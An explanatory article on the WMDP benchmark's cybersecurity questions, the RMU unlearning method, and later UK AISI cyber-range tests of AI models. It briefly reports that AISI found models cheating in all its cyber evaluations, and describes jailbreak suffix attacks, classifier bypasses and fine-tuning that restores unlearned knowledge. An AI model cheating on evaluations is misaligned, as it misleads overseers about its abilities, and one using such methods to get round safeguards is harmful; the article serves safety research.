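# Palash Oswal and the cybersecurity part of the WMDP benchmark

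## Who Palash Oswal is and what the WMDP project was

Palash Oswal is one of the 57 people who wrote *The WMDP Benchmark*, the 2024 paper by Li, Pan and colleagues. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The benchmark is a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that researchers use to estimate how much a large language model knows about topics closely related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Of these questions, 1,987 cover cybersecurity and are called WMDP-Cyber. The paper also introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model.

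### Oswal's part

Oswal is listed thirty-first in the paper's author list, under Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The list identifies institutions by number, with 17 for Carnegie Mellon and 1 for the Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit that led the project with the company Scale AI. Some text copies of the paper have lost digits from these numbers, which can make Oswal appear to work for the Center.

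Ten authors are marked as first, second or third co-authors, and the last two listed, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, share credit for advising. Oswal is in neither group. The author list doesn't show who did which tasks, so Oswal could have written questions, checked other people's questions or helped with the experiments.

Oswal's known training suggests a connection to the cybersecurity questions. The year before the WMDP paper came out, a Palash B. Oswal submitted a master's thesis in information security at Carnegie Mellon. This is very likely the same person, since the name, university and field all match. The thesis, *Improving Linux Kernel Fuzzing* (2023), is about an automated way of finding security flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program enormous numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and devices for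 all other programs. Fuzzing a kernel is difficult because the inputs are sequences of system calls, which are programs' requests to the kernel, and many faults appear only when certain calls are made in a certain order.

An older patch under the same name shows what such a fault can look like. In April 2021, a Palash Oswal sent the Linux developers a two-line fix for io_uring, the part of the kernel that lets programs submit read and write requests in batches. A kernel fuzzer called syzkaller had found a way to crash it. Oswal (2021) explained in the *io_uring* patch that a kernel thread handling new requests could call the routine for cancelling requests before setting up the record the kernel uses to track them. The pointer to that record was still empty, and the cancelling routine tried to write through it. With the fix, the routine checks the pointer first and returns immediately if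 it is empty.

Jens Axboe (2021), who maintains io_uring, replied within the hour that he had applied the patch and expanded its description. Oswal's merged patch has an added sentence explaining that the early return is safe because a task without such a record cannot have submitted any requests and so has nothing to cancel.

This developer is probably also the WMDP author, but this is unproven. The patch came from a personal address with no university affiliation, and the evidence for the link is an uncommon name and a thesis on the same technique two years later.

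Even if one person did all of this work, that does not establish who did what on WMDP. Yan Shoshitaishvili and Ruoyu Wang of Arizona State University are among the other listed authors with backgrounds in security. Kernel fuzzing is also a narrow speciality, while WMDP-Cyber's questions range from scouting a target to what an attacker does after breaking in. It is reasonable to infer that Oswal worked on the cybersecurity questions, but this is only an inference. The paper's arguments belong to all 57 authors jointly, so they can't be taken as Oswal's own opinions.

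### The motive for a public test

The stated motive for WMDP was an Executive Order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order called for an investigation into whether AI could help malicious actors develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons. WMDP covers chemical, biological and cyber weapons, but not radiological or nuclear ones.

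In cybersecurity, Li and colleagues worry mainly that AI could increase the number of attacks. A coding assistant may let novices carry out attacks that used to require training, and more attacks mean a greater chance that one seriously damages something like a power grid. They argue similarly that an assistant that can troubleshoot a stalled experiment could raise the number of people who try to build a biological weapon and put more strain on the measures meant to stop them. Both arguments hold even if AI only makes existing kinds of weapons easier to obtain.

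Governments and AI companies were already testing for such dangers in 2024, but Li and colleagues criticized the existing tests as narrow and private. One test might examine whether a model could guide a user through every step of building a biological weapon, another whether it could hack well enough to copy itself out of its developer's computers. A model that fails those tasks may still be useful to an attacker who takes a route that nobody thought to test. Because the tests were private, and often confined to the laboratory that had built them, researchers elsewhere could not check the results or use the tests to find out whether a proposed safeguard worked.

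The complaint about narrowness is fair, and WMDP avoids the problem by asking thousands of short questions, which cover far more material than a few elaborate exercises. But a multiple-choice question tests whether a model knows something, while an attack also requires putting many pieces of knowledge together in the right order. Li and colleagues accept this limitation. They take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high score doesn't show whether the model could use what it knows.

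Secrecy is harder to give up, because a public list of questions and answers about building weapons would help someone who wanted to build one. The team therefore wrote proxy questions, which ask about knowledge that leads to the dangerous material, borders on it or forms one part of it. The paper illustrates this with three levels of biological knowledge. The bottom level is textbook facts, such as what mitochondria do, which a model should keep. The top level is material like a recipe for smallpox, which nobody should publish. The questions come from the middle level, where the paper places expert virology such as reverse genetics, a set of techniques for reconstructing viruses. The assumption is that a model that has lost the middle level will be of little help with the top one. Before releasing the set, the team also removed sensitive material and anything covered by United States export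 controls.

### Who built it and how

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, does technical research on risks from AI. Its partner Scale AI, which Wang then ran, supplies AI developers with data that people have written or labelled, so producing a large set of expert-written questions was close to its ordinary business. The two worked with a consortium drawn from about twenty other institutions, including universities, the defence research firm RTX BBN Technologies and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent engineered pandemics.

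Academics and technical consultants in the three fields wrote the questions. They began with threat models, accounts of the steps an attacker would have to take, and then asked what the attacker would need to know at each step. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The set cost over $200,000 to develop, or at least $54 for each question that remains in it. This high cost is a reason to make the set public, since few university groups working on safeguards could pay for their own.

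The team chose the biology topics using a threat model, a standard account of how someone might develop a biological weapon. In this account, the person settles on an idea, looks up a design, builds the agent, tests it, learns from the results and repeats the cycle. The questions concentrate on agents that spread from person to person, such as influenza and smallpox, because Li and colleagues expect most new risk to come from advances in synthetic biology that make those agents easier to obtain or alter. For the first step, the team drew on the published history of biological weapons and terrorism. For the building step, it included methods for reconstructing viruses. For the last step, release, it chose to add nothing on pandemic pathogens beyond what the historical questions already contained. The team used the same approach for cybersecurity, basing the topics on the stages of a cyberattack.

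### Dual-use knowledge

Knowledge is dual-use when it serves both harmful and legitimate purposes. Li and colleagues classify AI itself as dual-use, along with gene editing and nuclear energy. Much of computer security is also dual-use, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws with the same tools. For example, the fuzzer's report on the io_uring crash contained what a developer needed to write a two-line fix, but an attacker could have used it to learn how to crash a machine running the faulty kernel.

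This makes deleting dangerous knowledge from a model much harder to justify in security than in virology, where few people outside a laboratory routinely need the material. Li and colleagues concede that removing security knowledge "may harm defenders as much as attackers". They tried to limit the damage by choosing questions about primarily offensive knowledge. They also suggest structured access, under which a company gives ordinary users a restricted model and vetted users, such as security professionals, the full one.

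### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove chosen knowledge. It gained ground as a response to privacy laws in Europe and California that gave people rights over their personal data. A company that had trained a model on someone's records needed a way to remove their influence without retraining from scratch. Most early methods therefore targeted single records or facts, while later ones had broader targets. In 2023, for instance, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter world from a model.

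Technical knowledge is harder to remove from a model than a customer's record or the Harry Potter books. Those are easy to identify, but nobody can list every web page, manual and forum post from which a model learned how software breaks. In 2024, Shashwat Goel, who is also a WMDP author, and others found that existing unlearning methods struggled when they did not have all the relevant training data. Li and colleagues claim that RMU overcomes this difficulty. They also objected to the tests then in use for unlearning, most of which measured whether a model had forgotten particular training examples or an artificially chosen set of them. WMDP was meant to provide a realistic target. An unlearning method succeeds on it if the model's accuracy on the questions falls while its scores on tests of general ability stay the same.

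The case for unlearning depends on the weaknesses of other safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model still has the knowledge, and users have repeatedly found wordings, called jailbreaks, that get past the refusal. Jailbreaking an unlearned model should reveal nothing dangerous. Developers can also filter hazardous texts out of the training data, but a determined user can put the missing material back by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts.

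That objection seems to count against unlearning too, since anyone who can fine-tune a filtered model can presumably fine-tune an unlearned one. Some companies, however, keep their models on their own servers and let customers fine-tune them there. Li and colleagues answer that such a company can run the unlearning step after the customer's training and before the customer uses the model, to remove any hazardous knowledge the customer has added. A company that publishes its model for download can't do this, because users can fine-tune the model on their own computers. Li and colleagues therefore recommend unlearning chiefly to companies that keep their models closed.

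### Two versions of the project

Li and colleagues changed both the test and the unlearning method after first releasing them. The first version had 4,157 questions and a method called CUT, for Contrastive Unlearn Tuning. The current version has 3,668 questions, about 12 per cent fewer, and replaces CUT with a simpler method called RMU. Early copies of the paper and articles based on them are still in circulation, so a reader may come across either question count and either method name. Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable, because a WMDP score is the share of questions a model gets right, and removing questions can raise or lower that share even if the model stays the same. Figures for CUT also don't show how well RMU works.

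## How the cybersecurity questions were designed

The cybersecurity questions follow the same three hazard levels as the biology ones. The bottom level is general computer security knowledge, all of which a model should keep, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malicious software. The top level is the ability to attack critical infrastructure such as a power grid. WMDP-Cyber tests the middle level, which covers the skills that lead up to finding flaws in software. Li and colleagues give the example of reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from its finished, machine-readable form.

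A proxy question can test a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the dangerous knowledge. For instance, research on making existing pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to designing new viruses, so a model that has lost its knowledge of that research should also have lost much of what it knew about designing viruses. Li and colleagues illustrate neighbours with chemistry, where questions on a single topic such as synthesis range from harmless to very sensitive, and they wrote questions near the boundary.

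The example for components is a cyberweapon, which needs a payload to do the damage, a trigger mechanism to determine when the damage happens, and an infection mechanism to get the weapon onto the target's machines. Someone who understands only one of these can't build the weapon, so a question about one part reveals less than a question about the whole.

Many components also have legitimate uses. Code that copies itself onto every machine in a network might be a worm or an ordinary update system. Reverse engineering fits poorly with the team's rule of choosing mainly offensive knowledge, because analysts also depend on it to take malware apart and stop it.

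### The four stages of an attack

The team organised the questions around four stages of a cyberattack, drawing on two established accounts of how intrusions unfold, one from Lockheed Martin and one from the research organisation MITRE.

During reconnaissance, the attacker collects information about the target, much of it from public sources such as Google or Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. The questions for this stage cover basic concepts and ways of gathering information. In the next stage, weaponization and vulnerability discovery, the attacker finds a flaw and writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. The questions for this stage test the ability to read code, interpret raw data from files and network traffic, and identify what well-known security tools are for. The team also included some very simple exploit-writing tasks.

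In the exploitation stage, the attacker launches the exploit against the target. The exploit delivers a payload that might install hidden software or just crash the machine. The questions on this stage cover common frameworks such as Metasploit, which package exploits with the tools for using them. In post-exploitation, the attacker is inside the machine and usually tries to keep control of it without anyone noticing. The questions on this stage cover frameworks such as Cobalt Strike. Companies also hire professionals to attack their systems with these frameworks, so even these questions cover knowledge that defenders use.

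| Group of questions | Number |
|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 271 |
| Reconnaissance | 20 |
| Weaponization: assembly review | 283 |
| Weaponization: function review | 300 |
| Weaponization: packet dissection | 298 |
| Weaponization: other | 361 |
| Exploitation | 272 |
| Post-exploitation | 182 |
| Total | 1,987 |

The figure for assembly review is the total minus the sum of the other seven groups. The four weaponization groups together have 1,242 questions, about 62 per cent of the set. Reconnaissance has so few questions that one answer changes a model's score on that stage by five percentage points.

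Li and colleagues concentrated on weaponization because it is often the hardest part of an attack. Finding a flaw in a valuable target and writing an exploit for it takes a lot of skill and sometimes years of work, but once someone has packaged the exploit into a framework, much less skilled attackers can use it. Li and colleagues also thought that language models might be especially helpful at this stage, since they can work through large amounts of disorganised data. These are good reasons to worry about weaponization, but a short question can't reproduce years of work on one target and can only test the reading skills that such work requires.

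Data crosses a network in packets, and each packet carries headers, which give delivery information as bytes in a fixed order. In an invented example of packet dissection, a question might give the first four bytes of a header in TCP, a protocol that carries web pages and email, as C3 50 01 BB. It might then ask which port, or numbered entrance, the packet is heading for on the receiving machine. Answering requires knowing that the first two bytes give the sender's port and the next two the receiver's, then converting 01 BB from base 16 to get 443, the usual port for encrypted web pages. Network engineers do the same when they look for faults. Assembly review requires similar care, because the reader has to track what each of a processor's low-level instructions changes.

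### What a score shows

GPT-4, one of OpenAI's leading models in early 2024, scored 55.3 per cent on WMDP-Cyber, where random guessing would give 25 per cent. It scored 82.2 per cent on the WMDP biology questions and 84.5 per cent on the computer security questions in MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge.

A low score is a less reliable sign of missing knowledge than Li and colleagues suggest, because of how they ran the test. The prompt ended with the word "Answer", and for the models they could download, they took whichever of the four letters the model rated most likely to come next. This left no room for working. Many people could decode the packet above on paper but not in their heads, and a model may likewise have the necessary knowledge and still pick the wrong letter. Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a low score in this format could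 underestimate what they can do.

Li and colleagues directly tested the proxy idea only once, using biology questions. While preparing the benchmark, they removed 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. They later gave these questions to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after unlearning. Both times, its accuracy was similar to that on the public biology questions, and they concluded that the public set was a reasonable proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

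This gives the idea some support, but it comes from one small model. The private questions were also written the same way as the public ones, so any accidental clues in the wording could appear in both. Li and colleagues did no such check for cybersecurity. Their case that WMDP-Cyber is a proxy for the ability to attack a power grid therefore depends on the threat model and the judgement of the experts who wrote the questions.

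The cybersecurity questions also went through less screening. In all three fields, the team immediately removed any questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those fields for sensitive information, but not the cybersecurity questions. That was a reasonable use of the experts' time. But if they found the cybersecurity questions comparatively mild, it is less obvious that a model without this knowledge would be much safer.

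Later researchers found that models could answer some WMDP questions by guessing from patterns. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous text out of training data, tested three models on the 1,273 biology questions by showing them only the answer options. All three chose correctly on the same 405 questions, or about 32 per cent. Three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20. The researchers dropped the 405 and kept the other 868 as a stricter test.

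WMDP-Cyber shows hints of the same problem. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines why unlearning held up poorly against attack on these questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 52 per cent of the 21 questions on which the attack raised the model's accuracy, and in 14 per cent of the other seven. If length gave no clue, the figure would be about 25 per cent. These results come from only 28 questions and one small model, so they are a reason to investigate further but don't establish how much of WMDP-Cyber is guessable.

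One of those questions is what the "max_len" flag does in LibFuzzer, a tool for fuzzing, which is the technique in Oswal's thesis. The flag sets the maximum length of a test input, which a reader could guess from the name without having used the tool. This knowledge also doesn't seem mainly offensive, since developers run LibFuzzer on their own code to find bugs before anyone else does.

### Testing whether a model can carry out an attack

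The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release, has moved from asking models questions to having them attack practice systems. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

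Because each exercise tests particular skills in isolation, AISI also built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The attack covers four subnets, or sections of the network, and about 20 machines, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

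The test leaves out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start and has planted the vulnerabilities that link one step to the next. The network has no human defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It finished once in ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated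 network attack*. Moonshot then released the model for anyone to download.

A completed run is evidence that a model can use what it knows, which WMDP-Cyber can't measure. A failed run is harder to interpret. AISI points out that a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan. For example, Mythos Preview initially failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer version finished that range in three of ten attempts.

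The result also depends on how long the model can keep working. AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so a model with a larger budget might get further. In July 2026, AISI also reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators have to check how a model reached its goal before they count the run as a success.

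Other researchers were more cautious about the models' abilities that summer. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) presented an open set of ranges for other researchers to use, as Li and colleagues had done with their questions. The team found that AI systems could exploit real flaws in websites and move through simulated company networks. But the results varied a lot between runs, and the systems struggled with long sequences of actions after breaking in. The team concluded that the systems were still far from able to carry out whole attacks reliably.

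AISI's next major result came in December 2026, on a harder range called Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building it, with stronger defences and no planted route in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

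The two successful models used knowledge of network protocols and operating system internals, which is close to what WMDP-Cyber's packet and assembly questions cover. Li and colleagues therefore seem to have chosen relevant subjects. But the models also designed experiments to test their ideas and built or repaired their own tools. A model that can do this may be able to work out facts it doesn't know, so a low score on a knowledge test is less reassuring.

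Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's security, said the results did not prove that AI could "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that they were also not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

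## How RMU removes knowledge and what the tests showed

RMU changes a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes as it reads. Each layer of the model takes the list for every token, changes it and passes it to the next layer, and the model uses the final list to predict what comes next. RMU trains the model so that text about hacking produces a list, partway through the layers, that the later layers can't use. Other text should produce nearly the same list as before.

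### The algorithm

The procedure starts with two copies of the same model. One stays frozen as a record of the original's behavior, and training changes the other. Li and colleagues choose a fairly early layer, the seventh in Zephyr-7B. They then generate a list of random numbers with as many entries as that layer's activations and scale it to a geometric length of 1. This is the random unit vector u. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a later analysis of the method, points out that they draw u once, before training, and keep it fixed throughout.

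Multiplying u by a fixed number c gives the target, c·u. The forget set is the collection of texts whose knowledge the model should lose, and the forget loss measures how far the activations on those texts are from the target:

Forget loss = the average of ‖a − c·u‖² over all tokens in the forget texts

Here, a is the changing model's activation for one token at the chosen layer. The double bars and the square stand for the sum of the squared differences between matching entries in the two lists.

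An activation in Zephyr-7B has 4,096 entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). If a token's activation is (1, 2), the differences are −5 and −6, and the forget loss is 25 + 36 = 61. If training moves the activation to (4, 6), the loss drops to 4 + 4 = 8 and the activation's length grows from about 2.2 to about 7.2.

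Training on this loss alone could ruin the model, because an easy way to reduce it is to push the activations for every text towards the target. The second loss prevents this. It uses a retain set of harmless texts and compares the two copies of the model:

Retain loss = the average of ‖a − a₀‖² over all tokens in the retain texts

The new symbol, a₀, is the frozen copy's activation for the same token at the same layer. If the frozen copy gives (1, 2) and the changing copy gives (1.1, 1.9), the retain loss is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Training then minimises the two losses together:

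Total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The number α sets how strongly training protects the harmless texts. For Zephyr-7B it was 1,200, so even the tiny drift in the last example would add 24 to the total, three times the forget loss of 8 in the example before it.

After each batch of texts, the training software calculates how the weights, the adjustable numbers in the model, affect the total loss and changes them slightly to reduce it. It changes only weights in the chosen layer and the two layers before it, which in Zephyr-7B are layers 5, 6 and 7 out of 32. Within these layers, Li and colleagues adjust only the parts called MLPs, which they describe as encoding the model's knowledge. Leaving the other weights unchanged saves memory, which made it practical to apply RMU to a model with 34 billion weights.

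The process is also short. Li and colleagues tried runs of 150, 300 and 500 batches. To remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge from the same model, they alternated single updates for each subject. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general ability.

The settings varied a lot from model to model. The value of c was 6.5 for Zephyr-7B but 300 for the two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, while α ranged from 350 to 1,600. Li and colleagues found these values by trial, so a developer using RMU on a new model would probably have to search for new ones.

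### Why RMU replaced CUT

CUT, the method in the first release, had the same retain loss but a more elaborate target. For each of six cybersecurity keywords, including "penetration testing", "malware analysis" and "reverse engineering", Li and colleagues gave the frozen model two short prompts, one telling it that it was a novice at the subject and the other that it was an expert. They subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones and treated the difference as a direction pointing away from expertise. For each training batch, CUT picked one of these directions at random and pushed the activations along it from their original values.

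When Li and colleagues tested CUT further, they found that it worked by making the activations larger. The original explanation, that CUT moved the model towards a beginner's understanding of hacking, was wrong. Steering towards a "novice" direction was unnecessary, so RMU drops the keywords and prompts and uses a single random direction.

RMU, the simpler method, also seems to have harmed Yi-34B's other abilities less than CUT did. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation in which GPT-4 grades the answers, CUT lowered Yi's score from 7.65 to 7.11, while RMU lowered it only to 7.59.

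RMU "removes knowledge" by feeding the later layers unusually large activations that they have trouble processing. This differs from making the model answer like a novice, whose answers would perhaps be vague or mistaken but still coherent. Dang, Pham and colleagues analysed RMU mathematically in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025). They concluded that pushing the activations towards a random target makes the model less confident in its choice of each next token, and that this is why it produces wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that c affects how closely the activations line up with the random direction and that its best value depends on the layer, which helps explain why Li and colleagues had to tune it.

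On this account, RMU disrupts the model's use of its knowledge, but much of that knowledge may still be there. In Zephyr-7B, RMU leaves the weights of 29 of the 32 layers unchanged. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* suggests the same in its title. Even so, Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), who built a system for an unlearning competition, described RMU as a prominent approach.

### The texts to forget and the texts to keep

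RMU never trains on the WMDP questions, so the forget set has to stand in for everything a model might have read about hacking.

For cybersecurity, the researchers searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code and documents, for passages matching a list of keywords. The list included "binary exploitation", "firmware extraction", "evading detection" and "fuzzing", the technique in Oswal's thesis. They then had a language model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for how much technical detail it gave about offensive hacking. They kept only passages rated 9 or higher. Under the rating instructions, a passage counted as offensive only if it contained procedures, details or code that would let a reader carry out an attack, so even a textbook passage about attacks did not count if it lacked that detail.

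The filter is a sensible way to find detailed material, but it doesn't account for who else needs that material. A thorough fuzzing tutorial could easily score 9, although defenders use fuzzing too. The threshold also depends on scores from one language model.

The biology forget set was closer to the test than the cybersecurity set was, because it included the scientific papers that experts had used to write the biology questions. The cybersecurity passages came from a general search, although Li and colleagues filtered them for relevance to WMDP-Cyber. The cybersecurity results are therefore better evidence that RMU can remove knowledge beyond the texts it trains on.

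Li and colleagues also collected a retain set for computing, using search terms such as "operating systems", "databases" and "web development", but they published it for other researchers instead of using it themselves. RMU worked better when the retain texts were very different from the forget texts, because similar texts could teach the model some of what it was supposed to lose. They therefore used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, although general encyclopedia articles give RMU very little information about which security knowledge to protect.

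### The 2024 results

Li and colleagues ran their experiments on three open models from 2023, all far weaker than today's leading systems. Zephyr-7B has 7 billion weights and Yi-34B has 34 billion. Mixtral-8x7B contains several parallel sets of MLPs and uses only some of them for each token.

*The WMDP Benchmark* compares RMU with three earlier methods on Zephyr-7B. LLMU trains a model to predict the forget texts badly and to give random responses to them. SCRUB uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and trains another copy to disagree with it on the forget texts and agree on the retain texts. SSD shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget texts than for the retain texts.

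| Zephyr-7B after | WMDP-Cyber (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| LLMU | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| SCRUB | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| SSD | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |

RMU lowered Zephyr's score on the cybersecurity questions to 28.2 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent, and its general knowledge score fell by one point. The other methods removed less of the cybersecurity knowledge and did more harm to the model's general abilities. After LLMU or SCRUB, the model could hardly hold a conversation.

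The comparison somewhat favors RMU because its three competitors were not designed for this task, and two of them, SCRUB and SSD, were originally methods for image classifiers. Li and colleagues did search for good settings for all three, and they suggest that SCRUB may have done badly because it needs most of the relevant training data. But a method that fails without that data is of little use for a subject like hacking, so the result shows that RMU suited the problem better. The older methods performed so poorly on Zephyr that Li and colleagues did not run them on the larger models.

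RMU had a similar effect on Yi-34B and Mixtral. Yi-34B fell from 49.7 to 29.0 per cent on WMDP-Cyber and from 72.6 to 70.6 on MMLU. Mixtral fell from 52.0 to 30.8 on WMDP-Cyber and from 68.2 to 67.1 on MMLU. Biology scores fell further, for example from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent on Zephyr, mainly because they were higher to begin with.

On WMDP-Cyber, none of the models fell quite as low as 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. With 1,987 questions, luck alone would rarely put a model more than two points above that, so even Zephyr's 28.2 per cent suggests more than guessing. The models may have kept some real knowledge, or they may have picked up clues in the wording of some questions.

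### The damage to ordinary security knowledge

RMU's main drawback was that it sharply lowered every model's score on MMLU's computer security subject, which is at roughly the level of an introductory course. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a large loss in one barely changes the overall score.

| Model | Computer security before (%) | Computer security after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65 | 45 |
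| Yi-34B | 84 | 46 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 80 | 58 |

Before unlearning, Yi was level with GPT-4 on this subject. Afterwards it got fewer than half the questions right.

The fairest way to compare the losses is to count only the points above chance, which is 25 per cent on both tests. Yi started 24.7 points above chance on WMDP-Cyber and lost 20.7 of them, about 84 per cent. On ordinary computer security it started 59 points above chance and lost 38, about 64 per cent. Zephyr lost about 83 per cent of its above-chance points on WMDP-Cyber and 50 per cent on computer security, and Mixtral lost about 79 and 40 per cent.

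For every model, RMU removed a larger share of the targeted knowledge than of ordinary knowledge, but the gap on Yi is small. Some overlap is unavoidable, because an introductory security course has to explain how attacks work. Yet a loss of 40 to 64 per cent is hard to explain by overlap alone, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removed introductory knowledge it should have left in place.

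On Zephyr, the score for college computer science barely changed, so RMU could separate security from programming in general, but it was much worse at separating attack techniques from the rest of security. The choice of texts probably explains this. A passage on defending a network shares much of its vocabulary with a passage on breaking into one, and the Wikipedia articles did little to keep the activations for such passages from changing. CUT, which used the same retain set, had caused the same problem, including an identical fall on Yi from 84 to 46.

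Another experiment showed that the problem wasn't specific to security. Li and colleagues used RMU to remove three ordinary academic subjects from Zephyr, with openly licensed textbooks as the forget sets, and measured the effect on neighbouring subjects. Removing economics worked fairly well. Accuracy on economics questions fell from 60.2 to 27.3 per cent, while accuracy on econometrics, the statistical study of economic data, fell only from 45.6 to 41.2. Law went badly because accuracy on jurisprudence, the theory of law, dropped from 71.3 to 37.0 per cent when accuracy on the law questions fell from 56.7 to 27.8.

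Security and law are both difficult to divide, perhaps because each consists largely of closely connected material with a shared vocabulary. Li and colleagues hoped later methods would make better use of the computing texts the team had collected, since those are more direct examples of what a model should keep.

### Looking for hidden knowledge

A model that scores low on multiple-choice questions may still contain the answers but no longer output them. Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in two ways.

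Li and colleagues first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the unlearned model's activations which of the four answers was correct. They trained the probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions, tested them on the other half, and repeated this at every layer. The probes did only slightly better than chance. If the model had computed the right answer internally and then suppressed it, a probe would probably have detected it at some layer.

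That rules out the simplest kind of concealment. But a linear probe can only find information that is encoded in a simple way, and it reads activations, which RMU disrupts. If the disruption stops the model from retrieving a fact, the fact won't appear in the activations even if the weights still contain it. The probe result therefore fits either explanation: the knowledge is gone, or the model can no longer retrieve it.

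The second test was an automated attack on Yi-34B. It adds a string of apparently meaningless characters to a request and keeps changing the string until the model starts to comply. Li and colleagues reworded one biology question and one cybersecurity question so that the original model refused to answer. The attack overcame those refusals in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a powerful graphics processor.

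The large difference supports the idea that unlearning is harder to get around than a trained refusal, and the gibberish is what one would expect from a method that scrambles a model's processing of a subject. However, the test used only one type of attack and one prompt for each of the two subjects. Li and colleagues call it a qualitative experiment in the paper, but they were less careful when they announced the first version of the project, writing that "even jailbreaking fails to elicit hazardous information". That claim is too general to support with two prompts. The attack also changed only the wording of the request, not the model's weights, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could do by training the model further.

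## Whether removing cyber knowledge reduces misuse

In support of unlearning, Li and colleagues argue that users can get around a model's refusals, but a model that lacks dangerous knowledge can't supply it even if they do. They add that a company that keeps its model on its own servers can remove the knowledge just before customers use the model and still give vetted defenders the full version.

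The argument also depends on a fifth claim, that an attacker who can't get the knowledge from one model can't easily get it elsewhere. The paper discusses this claim much less than the other four.

### Safeguards other than refusals

Few researchers doubt that users can get around refusals, but a company can also run classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that attackers find easy ways past classifiers too. *Deep Ignorance* presents a slightly more optimistic view, that classifiers will stop many attacks but not all. Unlearning could therefore still help, but only against attacks that get past every other defence.

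### Whether the knowledge is gone

If unlearning only hides knowledge, a determined user may still be able to extract it. RMU changes just three layers of a model, and Li and colleagues concede that it perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

"The WMDP Benchmark" tested whether cybersecurity knowledge could be restored after unlearning. The researchers applied unlearning to Mistral-7B, the model that Zephyr-7B is based on, and then trained it on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss levelled off. They used Mistral because Zephyr's instruction tuning made it hard to train on plain text. The extra training restored Mistral's score on WMDP-Cyber.

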